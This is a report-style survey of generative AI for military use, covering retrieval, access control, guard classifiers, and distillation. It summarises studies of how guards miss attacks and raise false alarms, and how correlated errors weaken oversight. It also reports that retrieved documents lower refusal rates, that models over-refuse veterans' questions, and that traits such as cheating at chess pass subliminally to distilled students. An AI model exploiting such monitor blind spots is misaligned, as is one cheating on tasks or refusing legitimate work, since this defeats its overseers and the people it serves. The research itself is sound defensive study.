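The US Army officers who write doctrine at Fort Leavenworth use generative AI as an assistant. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) reports that one AI-written question for a doctrine test relied on an outdated manual. The person preparing the test caught the error only because they were an expert on the topic. The outdated text may have come from a document store or from the model's training. Their directorate requires people to review every line of model output, which works for expert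 authors but less well for a private asking about evacuation times.

### Disputed intelligence

Unlike doctrine, which has one current edition, at least in principle, intelligence reports contradict one another, and often nobody yet knows which is right. If one report puts a tank company at a crossing and another puts it ten kilometers away, the useful answer gives both locations and the date and source of each report.

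Models often mishandle disagreement between sources unless the system around them is built for it. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to different kinds of disagreement. It succeeded 74.2 percent of the time when one answer was right and the conflicting sources were outdated or false, but only 36.2 percent of the time when the sources held conflicting opinions. A multi-step version of the system raised the success rate on conflicting opinions to 73.3 percent, so the weakness came largely from how the designers had set up the task.

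*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes a trade-off between presenting conflicting information and filtering out misinformation. A system that shows every version of events will pass on the enemy's deceptions, while one that selects a single version may omit a correct minority report. Three reports that repeat one informant can look like independent confirmation, so the record for each passage should name its original source as well as its publisher. Solopova and colleagues had their question-writing model present claims from such material as reported rather than as fact, and a military prompt could require the same.

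### Safe documents and unsafe answers

An and colleagues found that giving models source documents made most of them less cautious, even when the documents were safe. They put 5,592 harmful questions to each model, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 0.3 percent of the questions without passages and 9.2 percent with them. Harmful passages explain only part of the increase, since the rate was still 7.9 percent when the passages were safe. In one case, a model turned a text about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. An and colleagues suspect that models refuse less often because a request to summarize sources looks unlike the requests in safety training.

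*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a controlled follow-up, narrows the claim. It gave five models 346 harmful questions with four kinds of context: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. Every model was least safe when a document contained the answer. With documents that were only on the topic, three models gave unsafe answers at about their usual rate or below it, one slightly above it, and Qwen 2.5 clearly above it. Unrelated documents made all five safer, so longer context alone does not explain the increase in unsafe answers.

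A collection of military manuals resembles the test condition in which the model was given the answer, because the manuals contain real instructions on explosives and weapons. Fewer refusals could benefit soldiers with a legitimate need, since ordinary models often refused the veterans' questions. But refusal tests run on a model without documents no longer describe the system once someone connects the collection. No public study appears to have run either the veterans' questions or unlawful requests through a model with military documents attached.

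### Access by clearance, and tampering

A collection that serves a whole headquarters holds documents that some users may not see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways to enforce the limits in software:

- Metadata filtering stores the access rules with every passage and applies them during the search. A change of policy then means updating every affected passage.
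- Namespace separation keeps a separate index for each class of material. It gives the strongest isolation, but the number of indexes and duplicate copies grows quickly.
- Post-retrieval filtering searches everything and removes forbidden passages before the model reads them. It is easy to build and weak, because one failed filter exposes the material.

All three keep the access decision away from the model, which is essential. *ARBITER* (2025), a system that used language models to enforce access by role, was right 85 percent of the time. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), a trained classifier granted 18 percent of the requests it should have denied, and a model with 4 billion weights that made the decision as it wrote its answer granted half. Fixed rules applied to the user's login avoid these errors if the labels are correct,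 but they don't stop a model from combining permitted passages into a conclusion that deserves a higher classification.

Fine-tuning on secret documents offers no comparable control, because the model's weights retain traces of the documents no matter who is querying it. Everyone who can query the model therefore needs clearance for those documents.

An enemy can exploit this dependence on documents. Anyone who can add or alter a document in the store can change the answers, and those answers will still be fully grounded and correctly cited. The basic defenses are to let few people add documents, record who approved each one, and keep a digital fingerprint of every approved passage for software to check before using it. The fingerprint reveals any change made after approval, but it doesn't help if someone approved a false document, which is a constant risk with intelligence because the other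 side tries to plant false reports.

### Coverage, synthesis and upkeep

Restricting a system's sources also limits the questions it can answer. Ask Practical Law AI, which drew only on articles by its publisher's own lawyers, gave incomplete responses to 62 percent of questions. Vals AI found that ChatGPT, which could search the web, cited better sources than the closed legal products only on questions that needed the newest material. Some small models also refuse to answer when they have the evidence they need. In *GeopoliticalQA*, Mistral Nemo declined 18 percent of questions when the right passages were in its prompt, mostly without justification.

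Systems do worst on questions that span several documents. A search that returns eight or ten passages can miss one that the answer needs, and recall in *GeopoliticalQA* fell from 89 percent on factual questions to 78 percent on questions about risk. In the Vals AI test, systems scored 14 points lower on average on questions that involved several jurisdictions than on the rest, although ChatGPT's scores did not drop. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found no paper that measured whether analysts make better decisions with such tools. In one evaluation it describes, models produced usable drafts at the early stages of an analyst's work, but none wrote an acceptable report on a complex attacker.

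Fine-tuning beat retrieval on SALUTE's military questions, but retrieval is easier to update when doctrine changes. Staff can replace a manual in an afternoon and the next answer will cite the new edition, whereas a fine-tuned model needs new training data, another training run and new tests. But staff have to do this for every new edition of every manual, and they also have to withdraw the old edition and correct the labels on its passages. Duplicates accumulate easily. In *GeopoliticalQA*, about 2.8 percent of the passages were exact copies, and its builders did not check for reissued reports or for annual editions that reuse most of the previous year's text.

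## Measured error rates of guard classifiers

A rule-based validator can confirm that an answer cites a passage in the approved collection, but not that the passage supports the answer. A guard classifier can attempt that second check because it is a trained model that compares what two texts mean. It can also flag a request for a forged medical record when the request contains no suspicious words. But the guard makes errors of its own, and nobody can list them in advance by reading a rule, as they can with a validator. Developers have to run the guard on labeled examples and count its mistakes.

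### How developers build a guard

Some of the best-documented guards come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a policy that listed forbidden and permitted content in plain language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list included purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list included explaining high-school chemistry. A language model trained only to be helpful wrote requests and answers for each category, and the team labeled each text by its category. They varied the wording, translated some examples and added a large amount of harmless text. They then fine-tuned a language model on this data to score each text by its estimated probability of breaking the policy.

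The system blocks any text whose score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad text but raises more false alarms. To choose one, a developer can run the guard on many ordinary messages and pick the score that only 0.1 percent of them exceed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's revision of the method, used this procedure on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Two guard systems set to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat flagged 0.073 and 0.038 percent of Anthropic's own traffic, so a threshold set on one collection gives a different rate on another. A military unit would have to set the threshold on many thousands of its own messages, because 0.1 percent of a 1,000-message sample is a single message.

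A guard can read the request before the main model does, the output once it is finished, or the output as the model writes it. In the last case, the guard scores at each token how likely the complete text is to break the policy, and the program stops the model once the score passes the threshold. This suits a chatbot, whose users watch the text appear, but the program can't take back text it has already shown. During Anthropic's tests, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged an output, which is probably enough for a whole nine-line request. A form-filling system can hold the form until the guard has read all of it.

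The guard for an evacuation request would also need to see the original message, because "N" in line 6 is wrong only if the sender reported enemy soldiers. Cunningham and colleagues measured a similar advantage in their own field. Paid testers found 0.009 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts when one guard read the request and output together, compared with 0.019 when separate guards read them.

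### Two false alarms for every real one

In an invented example, a guard screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 (1 percent) are faulty. It catches 95 percent of the faulty messages and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones. It therefore misses 5 faulty messages and raises 293 alarms, of which 198 are false and 95, about a third, are correct.

If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are faulty, $d$ the share of those the guard catches and $f$ the share of good messages it wrongly flags, then

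$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

| Faulty messages in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 200 | 5% |

The guard has the same error rates in every row. A smaller share of its alarms are correct as the main model improves, because there are fewer faults to find and just as many good messages to flag by mistake.

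At two minutes per alarm, an operator would need nearly ten hours to check 293 alarms and would spend about two-thirds of that time on good messages. An operator who finds that two in three alarms are false has reason to check later ones less carefully. If the operator wrongly dismisses one in five real alarms, the guard and operator together stop 76 faulty messages instead of 95. Every genuine evacuation request that the guard flags is also delayed.

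For nine alarms in ten to be real at this fault rate, the guard could wrongly flag only about 0.1 percent of good messages. General-purpose filters can wrongly flag far more. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.4 percent of material from Wikipedia between July and September 2025. Wikipedia articles seldom break such policies, so most of those flags were probably false.

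### Independent tests of public guards

Meta's Llama Guard series, begun in 2023, is one of the best-known families of public guards. Each model labels a request or response "safe" or "unsafe" according to a fixed list of civilian harms. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five Llama Guard models and 13 other guards on 1,993 English and Chinese requests and 5,000 model responses. It scored each guard by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful texts the guard flagged and the share of flagged texts that were harmful.

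| Guard | Released | Training examples | F1, requests | F1, responses | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1, 7 billion weights | 2023 | 13,997 | 39.9 | 34.7 | Misses |
| Llama Guard 2, 8 billion | 2024 | Not listed | 70.5 | 63.4 | False alarms |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 2024 | Not listed | 73.1 | 66.0 | Misses |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 2025 | Not listed | 66.5 | 62.9 | Misses |
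| PolyGuard, 8 billion | 2025 | 1.91 million | 91.2 | 84.2 | Balanced on requests |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | 2026 | 2.80 million | 88.3 | 86.1 | Fairly balanced on responses |

Llama Guard 4 scored lower than Llama Guard 3, so a developer can't assume that the newest version is the best. F1 scores also overstate how well a guard will perform if its real traffic is mostly harmless. PolyGuard missed 9.6 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 9.1 percent of the harmless ones. Since 57 percent of the test requests were harmful, most of its alarms were real. If only 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the same error rates would give 90 real alarms and about 900 false ones.

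The ranking is also somewhat uncertain. Three language models labeled the test items by majority vote, and people relabeled an item only when none of the models in the majority could quote words to justify the label. One of the three was a Qwen model, and PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard are fine-tuned Qwen models, so part of their lead may come from making the same mistakes as that labeler.

Some guards explain their verdicts, which could help an operator check an alarm quickly. Wu and colleagues compared several guards' explanations with the words that justified the correct label, and the best overlap was 14.9 percent. This probably understates how useful the explanations are, because every extra word in an explanation lowers the score, but an operator should still read the message itself.

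In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate overall, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, classified 91.0 percent of the prompts from public collections correctly, but only 33.8 percent of 145 prompts written for the study. Young suspects that guards had seen the public prompts in training. But the new prompts were also a deliberately difficult mix, so the experiment can't separate memorization from difficulty. The accuracy of one of IBM's Granite Guardian models fell by only 6.5 points between the two sets.

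The three Llama Guard models Young tested passed 97 to 99 percent of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5 to 21.8 percent of harmful ones. A buyer who looked only at false alarms would have chosen one of them. Two other guards sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, because a guard made from a language model can still generate any text. Constrained decoding would prevent this by limiting the guard's output to the two verdicts.

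### Anthropic's results on one narrow subject

Anthropic's guards have much lower false-alarm rates, partly because they screen for much less content, namely detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the 2025 study, a guarded model refused more than 95 percent of attempts to bypass its defenses and obtain chemical-weapons information, compared with 14 percent for the same model without guards. The guards raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7 percent.

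The 2026 system flagged 0.05 percent of a month's real traffic. A probe first reads the main model's internal representations, with almost no extra computation, and passes about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger guard. In about 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one way to get substantially detailed answers to most of the forbidden test questions.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but most of that fall came before the new design, since their own version of the earlier system flagged only 0.073 percent of traffic. The evidence on resistance is thin. The four systems they compared had 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious weaknesses, and a difference between 2 and 1 could be chance. Expert testers outside the paid program found ways past one of the intermediate versions. Anthropic ran all these tests on its own product.

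A guard that wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of good messages would raise only about five false alarms in the earlier example, alongside 95 correct ones. A military developer might get closer to that rate by building a separate guard for each narrow fault than by building one for every kind of harm. The developer can't assume Anthropic's rate will hold for military messages, though, because ordinary customers rarely write about nerve agents, whereas line 9 of an evacuation request is for reporting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear contamination. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than other guards did. A guard with a low average rate of false alarms can therefore still have a high rate for the people who work closest to the forbidden subject.

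### Military language under civilian policies

Civilian policies treat violence, weapons and injury as warning signs, but military messages mention them routinely. Changing the written policy may not be enough. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models given an explicit criterion sometimes relied on broad ideas of safety instead, blocking requests that mentioned harmful procedures even when the criterion allowed the requests.

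The clearest military example comes from the veterans' refusal benchmark. FitzGerald and colleagues first used a judge model alone to identify refusals, but it marked many complete answers as refusals or evasions. They think the violent content typically triggered the judge's own safety training, after which it misunderstood the task. Their final method therefore has a program search for refusal phrases first. The judge's task was simpler than a guard's, since it only had to recognize whether the question had been answered.

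The benchmark may also have measured the effect of commercial filters. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank reply to 12.8 percent of the veterans' questions and 22.9 percent of the 1,047 machine-written ones. FitzGerald and colleagues presume that filters running alongside the model caused the blanks, and point out that a military customer could have such filters changed or removed much more easily than the model's own behavior. This is an advantage of keeping the guard separate from the model, but a blank reply doesn't tell the operator why the request was blocked. A military system should therefore report the block and pass the request to a person.

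Nobody appears to have published false-alarm rates for Llama Guard or its competitors on real military traffic. A unit could easily measure this by running a guard over a few thousand past messages that the unit knows are legitimate.

### Rules of engagement as a guard's policy

A guard trained on the law of armed conflict would fit the work better, but there seems to be no public example. Johns and colleagues suggest using their 519 questions on the rules of war to train small models that flag breaches of doctrine in the output of larger planning systems. That would be a small training set, since the smallest one listed in *TRACE* has 10,500 examples. Johns and colleagues also found that models identified facts in a scenario more reliably than they weighed competing values, so a guard trained this way might be weakest on proportionality.

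*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guards in another specialist field, the rules of conduct for California lawyers, and the results varied widely. The 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian wrongly flagged between 0 and 27 percent of acceptable text, depending on the category. Its 5-billion-parameter version and Google's ShieldGemma wrongly flagged none. A guard that never flags anything would also have a rate of zero, so a zero is good only if the guard also catches violations.

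Some newer guards read a written policy along with each message, so an organization can change the rules without retraining. The closest military example is a checkpoint system in *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), where a judge model checks another model's decisions against written rules of engagement. One rule forbids pursuing people outside the perimeter without authorization, which an ordinary program could check from coordinates and a log of orders. Another requires defensive monitoring whenever intent is ambiguous, which such a program couldn't determine.

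Current models apply such policies poorly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading general-purpose models and five guards on 1,000 conversations, each with policies of about 20 rules. The model had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke. The best performer, GPT-5.5, did so in 54.0 percent of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3 percent when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and to 12.9 percent when the policy also used invented concepts. Exact matching is a strict standard, since a guard that names one rule too many may still block the right message. But rules of engagement depend heavily on exceptions and conditions, which lowered GPT-5.5's score in this test.

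A correct verdict doesn't prove that the guard followed the policy. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) removed only the rule that each unsafe conversation broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard, an 8-billion-weight guard built to follow supplied policies, changed its verdict in only 36 percent of cases. A general-purpose Qwen3 model with half as many weights did so in 64 percent, or 82 percent when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 percent. Li, Zhao and Xiao were promoting their own guard, but a buyer can easily repeat both tests on any product.

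### Blind spots shared by guard and model

In military triage, "expectant" describes a casualty who is unlikely to survive, but in most civilian text it means pregnant. If the main model and the guard both learned mainly from civilian text, both may misread the word, and the guard will then approve the wrong form. If 30 of the 100 faulty messages in the earlier example contain an error of this kind, the guard misses all 30 and its advertised 5 percent of the other 70, so about 34 faults get through instead of 5.

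*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models make similar mistakes, and that their errors overlap more among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as capability rises. Using a better guard to monitor a better model may therefore help less than their separate test scores suggest.

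Adding more guards runs into the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten judge models had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard statistical formula gives $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21) = 3.5$, so ten such judges provide about as much evidence as three or four independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges and a different kind of model, built for making decisions, made nearly all the same confident errors. FitzGerald and colleagues' three judges almost always agreed, but nobody has yet measured them against human labels, so they could also be making the same errors.

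Military developers could easily pair a model with a guard from the same family without noticing. The model in *SALUTE* and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard both come from Qwen3-8B. EdgeRunner 20B comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and OpenAI built its guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, on the same family. No one has measured how much the errors in these pairs overlap.

A guard that works differently can reduce the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate guard agreed less on attack scores than two separate guards did, and that combining the probe with one guard worked better than combining the two guards. A probe needs access to the main model's internal representations, so a unit that rents its model from a remote service usually can't build one. Any unit can still collect the forms its own model has filled in wrongly and count how many the guard flags. A test set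 written by someone else may contain few of the errors the guard and the model share.

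## Comparisons of distilled small models with their large teachers

The models that did best in most of these tests are too large for a vehicle computer, and a vehicle can't reach a remote model when its radio link fails. Distillation transfers a large teacher model's skill at one task to a small student model. The student can learn from the teacher's labels, its full output probabilities or its written reasoning.

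### What the student learns from

Labels are the simplest training data a teacher can provide. The teacher assigns a precedence code to each of several thousand radio messages, and the student trains on those codes as it would on codes assigned by a person. The developer needs the messages but doesn't need people to label them.

A label discards the probabilities that the teacher gave to the alternatives. To keep them, the developer trains the student to reproduce the whole distribution. Sander, Moe and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Edge AI Deployment*, give the usual loss. Let $p_i$ be the teacher's probability for option $i$ and $q_i$ the student's, both computed from their scores with the same temperature formula as in generation. Then

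$$\text{loss} = T^2 \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The developer raises the temperature $T$ so that small probabilities count for more. This also shrinks the training steps, which the factor $T^2$ offsets. The following example uses invented scores for a message about a badly bleeding leg, with only three possible codes.

| Code | Teacher's score | Teacher, $T=1$ | Teacher, $T=2$ | Student's score | Student, $T=2$ |
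|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, urgent | 4 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 3 | 0.58 |
| B, urgent-surgical | 3 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.21 |
| C, priority | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.21 |

The sum is 0.093, and multiplying by $T^2 = 4$ gives a loss of 0.37. The student already gives "A" about the right probability, but it treats "B" and "C" as equally likely. Training on the teacher's probabilities moves probability from "C" to "B". Training on the label "A" alone would lower both equally, so the student would not learn from this message that the wound is close to a surgical case.

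Developers often train a student on both text and the teacher's probabilities. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) trained students on the actual next tokens and on the averaged scores of two teachers, with a temperature of 2 and a weight of 0.5 between the two losses. Training on probabilities requires the teacher's scores, which a remote service may not supply, whereas training on labels or written reasoning requires only the teacher's text.

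Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, tested the use of reasoning. They showed the teacher about ten worked examples and had it write a short justification with each answer. The student then learned two tasks, giving the answer and writing the justification, with a marker at the start of each input to indicate which one was wanted. The training loss was

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$$

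where $\lambda$ sets how much the justifications count. In use, the student gives only the answer, so the reasoning adds no delay and produces no free text that a mask would have to block.

### Students that can return only fixed labels

A developer can train a classifier instead of a generative student, which can write any text. The classifier's final layer outputs only a score for each permitted label. For fields that copy part of the message, the developer can train an extractor, which marks where the relevant words begin and end.

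A classifier for line 3 of a single-casualty evacuation request could have seven labels: the five precedence codes, "not stated" and "not an evacuation request". It can make 42 kinds of mistake (7 × 6). A tester can list them all, collect messages to test for the dangerous ones and count how often each occurs. Returning "C" for a patient who needs "B" extends the evacuation time limit from one hour to four, so this mistake needs far more test messages than confusing "D" with "E".

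A generative student is not limited to a fixed list of outputs. It might return the wrong code, a paragraph of medical advice or a complete request with invented coordinates, and testers can find these errors only by reading what it writes. If a soldier asks how long a tourniquet can stay on, the generative student may answer. The classifier can only return a precedence code, which would be wrong but could not be mistaken for treatment advice.

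An extractor for line 1 can return only text that appears in the message, so it can pick the wrong grid but can't return one that isn't there. A 60-token message contains 1,830 possible stretches of text. An ordinary program then converts the extracted text, such as "November Kilo 4150 7720", into the required format.

Constrained decoding can limit a generative model to the same codes, but only while the mask is working. The classifier needs no mask because it can output only those codes. Its inputs are still unlimited, so its error rate on new messages can only be estimated. Separate students for separate lines can also contradict each other, for example on the number of patients, so the system still needs a validator to compare the lines.

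### Comparisons with larger models

Nearly all published comparisons use civilian tasks. No public study appears to have distilled a model to fill in a military message. FitzGerald and colleagues made EdgeRunner 20B by fine-tuning an existing model without making it smaller, so it is not an exception.

Hsieh and colleagues used a teacher with 540 billion weights, Google's PaLM, and students with 220 million to 11 billion. The table gives the smallest student's percentage accuracy after training on human labels with and without a larger model's reasoning. In the first two tests, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

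| Training of the student | e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | ANLI (harder sentence pairs) | Common sense | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Labels and reasoning from a 20-billion-weight model | 89.1 | 48.2 | 63.3 | 63.0 |
| Labels and reasoning from the 540-billion-weight model | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

The reasoning helped most on the harder sentence pairs, though the student still got half of them wrong. The reasoning added one to three points on the other tests. When the student had to write the reasoning and the answer as a single text, it did slightly worse than with labels alone on two of the four tests.

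Hsieh and colleagues also report that a student with 770 million weights beat the teacher on the harder sentence pairs after training on 80 percent of the human-labeled data. That comparison favors the student, which had trained on the task while the teacher saw only a few examples in its prompt. When students learned from the teacher's labels and reasoning instead of human labels, one with 11 billion weights still beat the teacher on three of the four tests. It did worse than the teacher on the maths problems, where only 800 examples were available, but caught up after the researchers added unlabeled problems from another collection.

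*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) is closer to form-filling. It trained a student with 0.6 billion weights to fill in the fields of a fixed JSON schema. The student ran about 40 times faster than the larger model it was meant to replace. Its quality varied by field and by teacher, and a teacher of the same size that did not reason before answering produced a student no better than the untrained starting model. The study therefore recommends mapping which fields to give the small model. For the evacuation request, such a map might assign the grid and the smoke code to the student and the precedence code to a larger model or a person. However, a panel of three judge models supplied the standard for the test data, with no human labels, so the student may share errors with its judges.

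Distillation can work without changing any weights. In *D-Skill* (2026), a model compares the teacher's and the student's attempts at a set of training tasks and writes the lessons into a document, which the student reads before each new task. With this document, a smaller version of GPT-5.6 closed 83.4 percent of its gap to the teacher on spreadsheet tasks, at roughly an eighth of the teacher's cost per task, and 94.6 percent in a simulated environment, at roughly a sixth. Staff can read and correct the document, which they can't do with weights. But the student remains a general-purpose model, and these results are weak evidence of how models small enough for a laptop would perform.

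### The case for small models and the replies to it

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by NVIDIA researchers, argues that most of the work inside agents is narrow and repetitive. Agents are programs in which a model calls other software to complete a task in several steps. The paper defines a small model as one that runs fast enough to serve one user on a common consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion weights. It estimates that a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. A developer can also train a small model to use only the output format that the receiving software needs.

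This argument relies on other people's benchmarks, and some of those comparisons make small models look better than they should. For example, the paper compares one small family with much larger models released two years earlier, but a unit choosing a system today would compare models released at about the same time.

The paper also answers the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small model of the same generation, even on a narrow task. It replies that developers can fine-tune the small model until it is reliable enough, and that agents break hard problems into simple steps. This reply is more convincing for copying a frequency than for judging a wound from a garbled message, because smaller steps do not remove the difficulty of interpreting what the sender meant.

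The other objection is that many specialized models can cost more than one large shared model, because the shared model is easier to keep in use and someone has to run each small one. The paper accepts this objection as valid but says the answer depends on the case. An armored vehicle without a communications link can't use a shared model, so the cost comparison matters less there than whether the small model is accurate enough.

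*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also favors small models by default but recommends keeping large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgments. Assigning precedence is one such judgment, but a disconnected vehicle can't reach a large model, so the only fallback is a person.

### Recovering a pruned model

Pruning shrinks a model by deleting parts of it, and the developer then retrains what remains. Sander and colleagues asked whether distillation or ordinary fine-tuning recovers more of the lost accuracy. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work and employs one of the researchers. The team presented it at a military communications conference in October 2025, but the test was civilian and consisted of five-option multiple-choice questions about common sense.

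The study pruned two copies of OLMo2, an open model with 7 billion weights, in steps. After each step, one copy was retrained on the correct answers. The other was trained on the probabilities of the unpruned model, its teacher, and needed no correct answers. The table shows results from training on all 9,741 questions. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, so a lower value means the model is more certain.

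| Share of weights kept | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, distilled | Entropy, fine-tuned | Entropy, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (unpruned) | 74.7% | 74.7% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 81% | 63.9% | 63.7% | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 61% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 36.5% | 39.0% | 1.01 | 0.87 |

At half size, the distilled copy led by 2.5 points, or about 28 of the 1,140 test questions, which could be chance. With less training data it always led, by 3.3 to 5.5 points, so the advantage is probably real but small. Both copies lost about half of the original model's accuracy, and a forward pass took about two-thirds as long as in the original.

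The difference in certainty may matter more. With 81 percent of its weights, the fine-tuned copy was 11 points less accurate than the original, but its answers were more certain. The distilled copy lost as much accuracy, and its answers became less certain. A system that passes low-confidence cases to a person would probably catch more of the distilled copy's errors, though Sander and colleagues did not test this.

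They also note that their pruning was deliberately crude. When half the weights were left, only about a tenth of the neurons in the pruned layers remained. They cite another method that halves a model with a loss of 2 to 4 percent. Their figures therefore compare two ways of retraining and don't show how well a good half-size model can perform.

### Abilities left over from pretraining

A small model isn't necessarily narrow, because most students are pretrained on a great deal of general text before distillation. Training a student on precedence codes changes what it usually outputs, but its weights may retain much of what it learned in pretraining.

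Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Lee and colleagues who studied output formats, showed this directly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one, the teacher, on English alone. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and an untrained model with random weights, to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities on both languages.

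After training, both students matched the teacher almost perfectly, so they would have appeared equally ignorant of Korean in a test of their outputs. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each on Korean text for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual student recovered the language quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never known it. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove the ability to multiply and divide.

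Developers rarely have a teacher that never learned the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues therefore took an ordinary model, used existing methods to suppress the ability, and distilled that model into a student with random initial weights. Fine-tuning restored the ability much more slowly in the student than in the suppressed model, and in some cases about as slowly as in a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data.

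Starting from random weights means paying for something close to full pretraining. A cheaper version damages the suppressed model's weights $\theta$ only partly before repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1. More damage made the ability harder to restore, but the repair also took more computation. At the strongest setting, the method matched training from scratch on filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

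The method worked less well on a model of realistic size, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. It made knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks harder to restore, but it lowered the score on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88 percent, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little text for the repair, only 0.015 percent of the amount used in the original pretraining.

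Retraining tests measure the danger that an enemy will capture a military device and retrain the student model on it. A separate test is needed for ordinary operators, who can get out-of-scope answers from a generative student without retraining it. A classifier can't give such answers, although an enemy who captured it could attach a new output layer to its weights.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

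A student can also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody meant to teach it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher with a preference for owls could pass it on through lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers from the teacher's output, trained a student on the lists, and found that it named owls as its favorite animal more often. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, occurred when the teacher and student came from the same base model, the pretrained model that developers start from, but not when they came from different ones.

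One proposed explanation is that a model's tokens are entangled. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work in which raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087". Training a student on lists with slightly too many such numbers might then push it toward owls. A model with different weights would have different entanglements.

More serious traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then had it generate number lists. Students trained on the lists answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and never for the others. In another experiment, when a teacher cheated at a computer chess task, its students cheated in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the untrained model.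 Students of teachers that didn't cheat showed no increase.

Dubiński and colleagues tested once whether transfer depends on the student and teacher sharing a base model, and the result was consistent with that condition. After training on unrelated answers, a student with the same base model as its teacher improved from 27.3 to 59.8 percent at counting letters. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 percent, no better than before. They present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens. Several experiments trained students on the teacher's probabilities, but transferring the French rule through the generated numbers alone took 50 times as much data.

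Two other 2026 studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared only with LoRA and disappeared when training changed all the weights. LoRA uses fewer computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one case, the student named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, and in 12.9 percent without any opening instructions.

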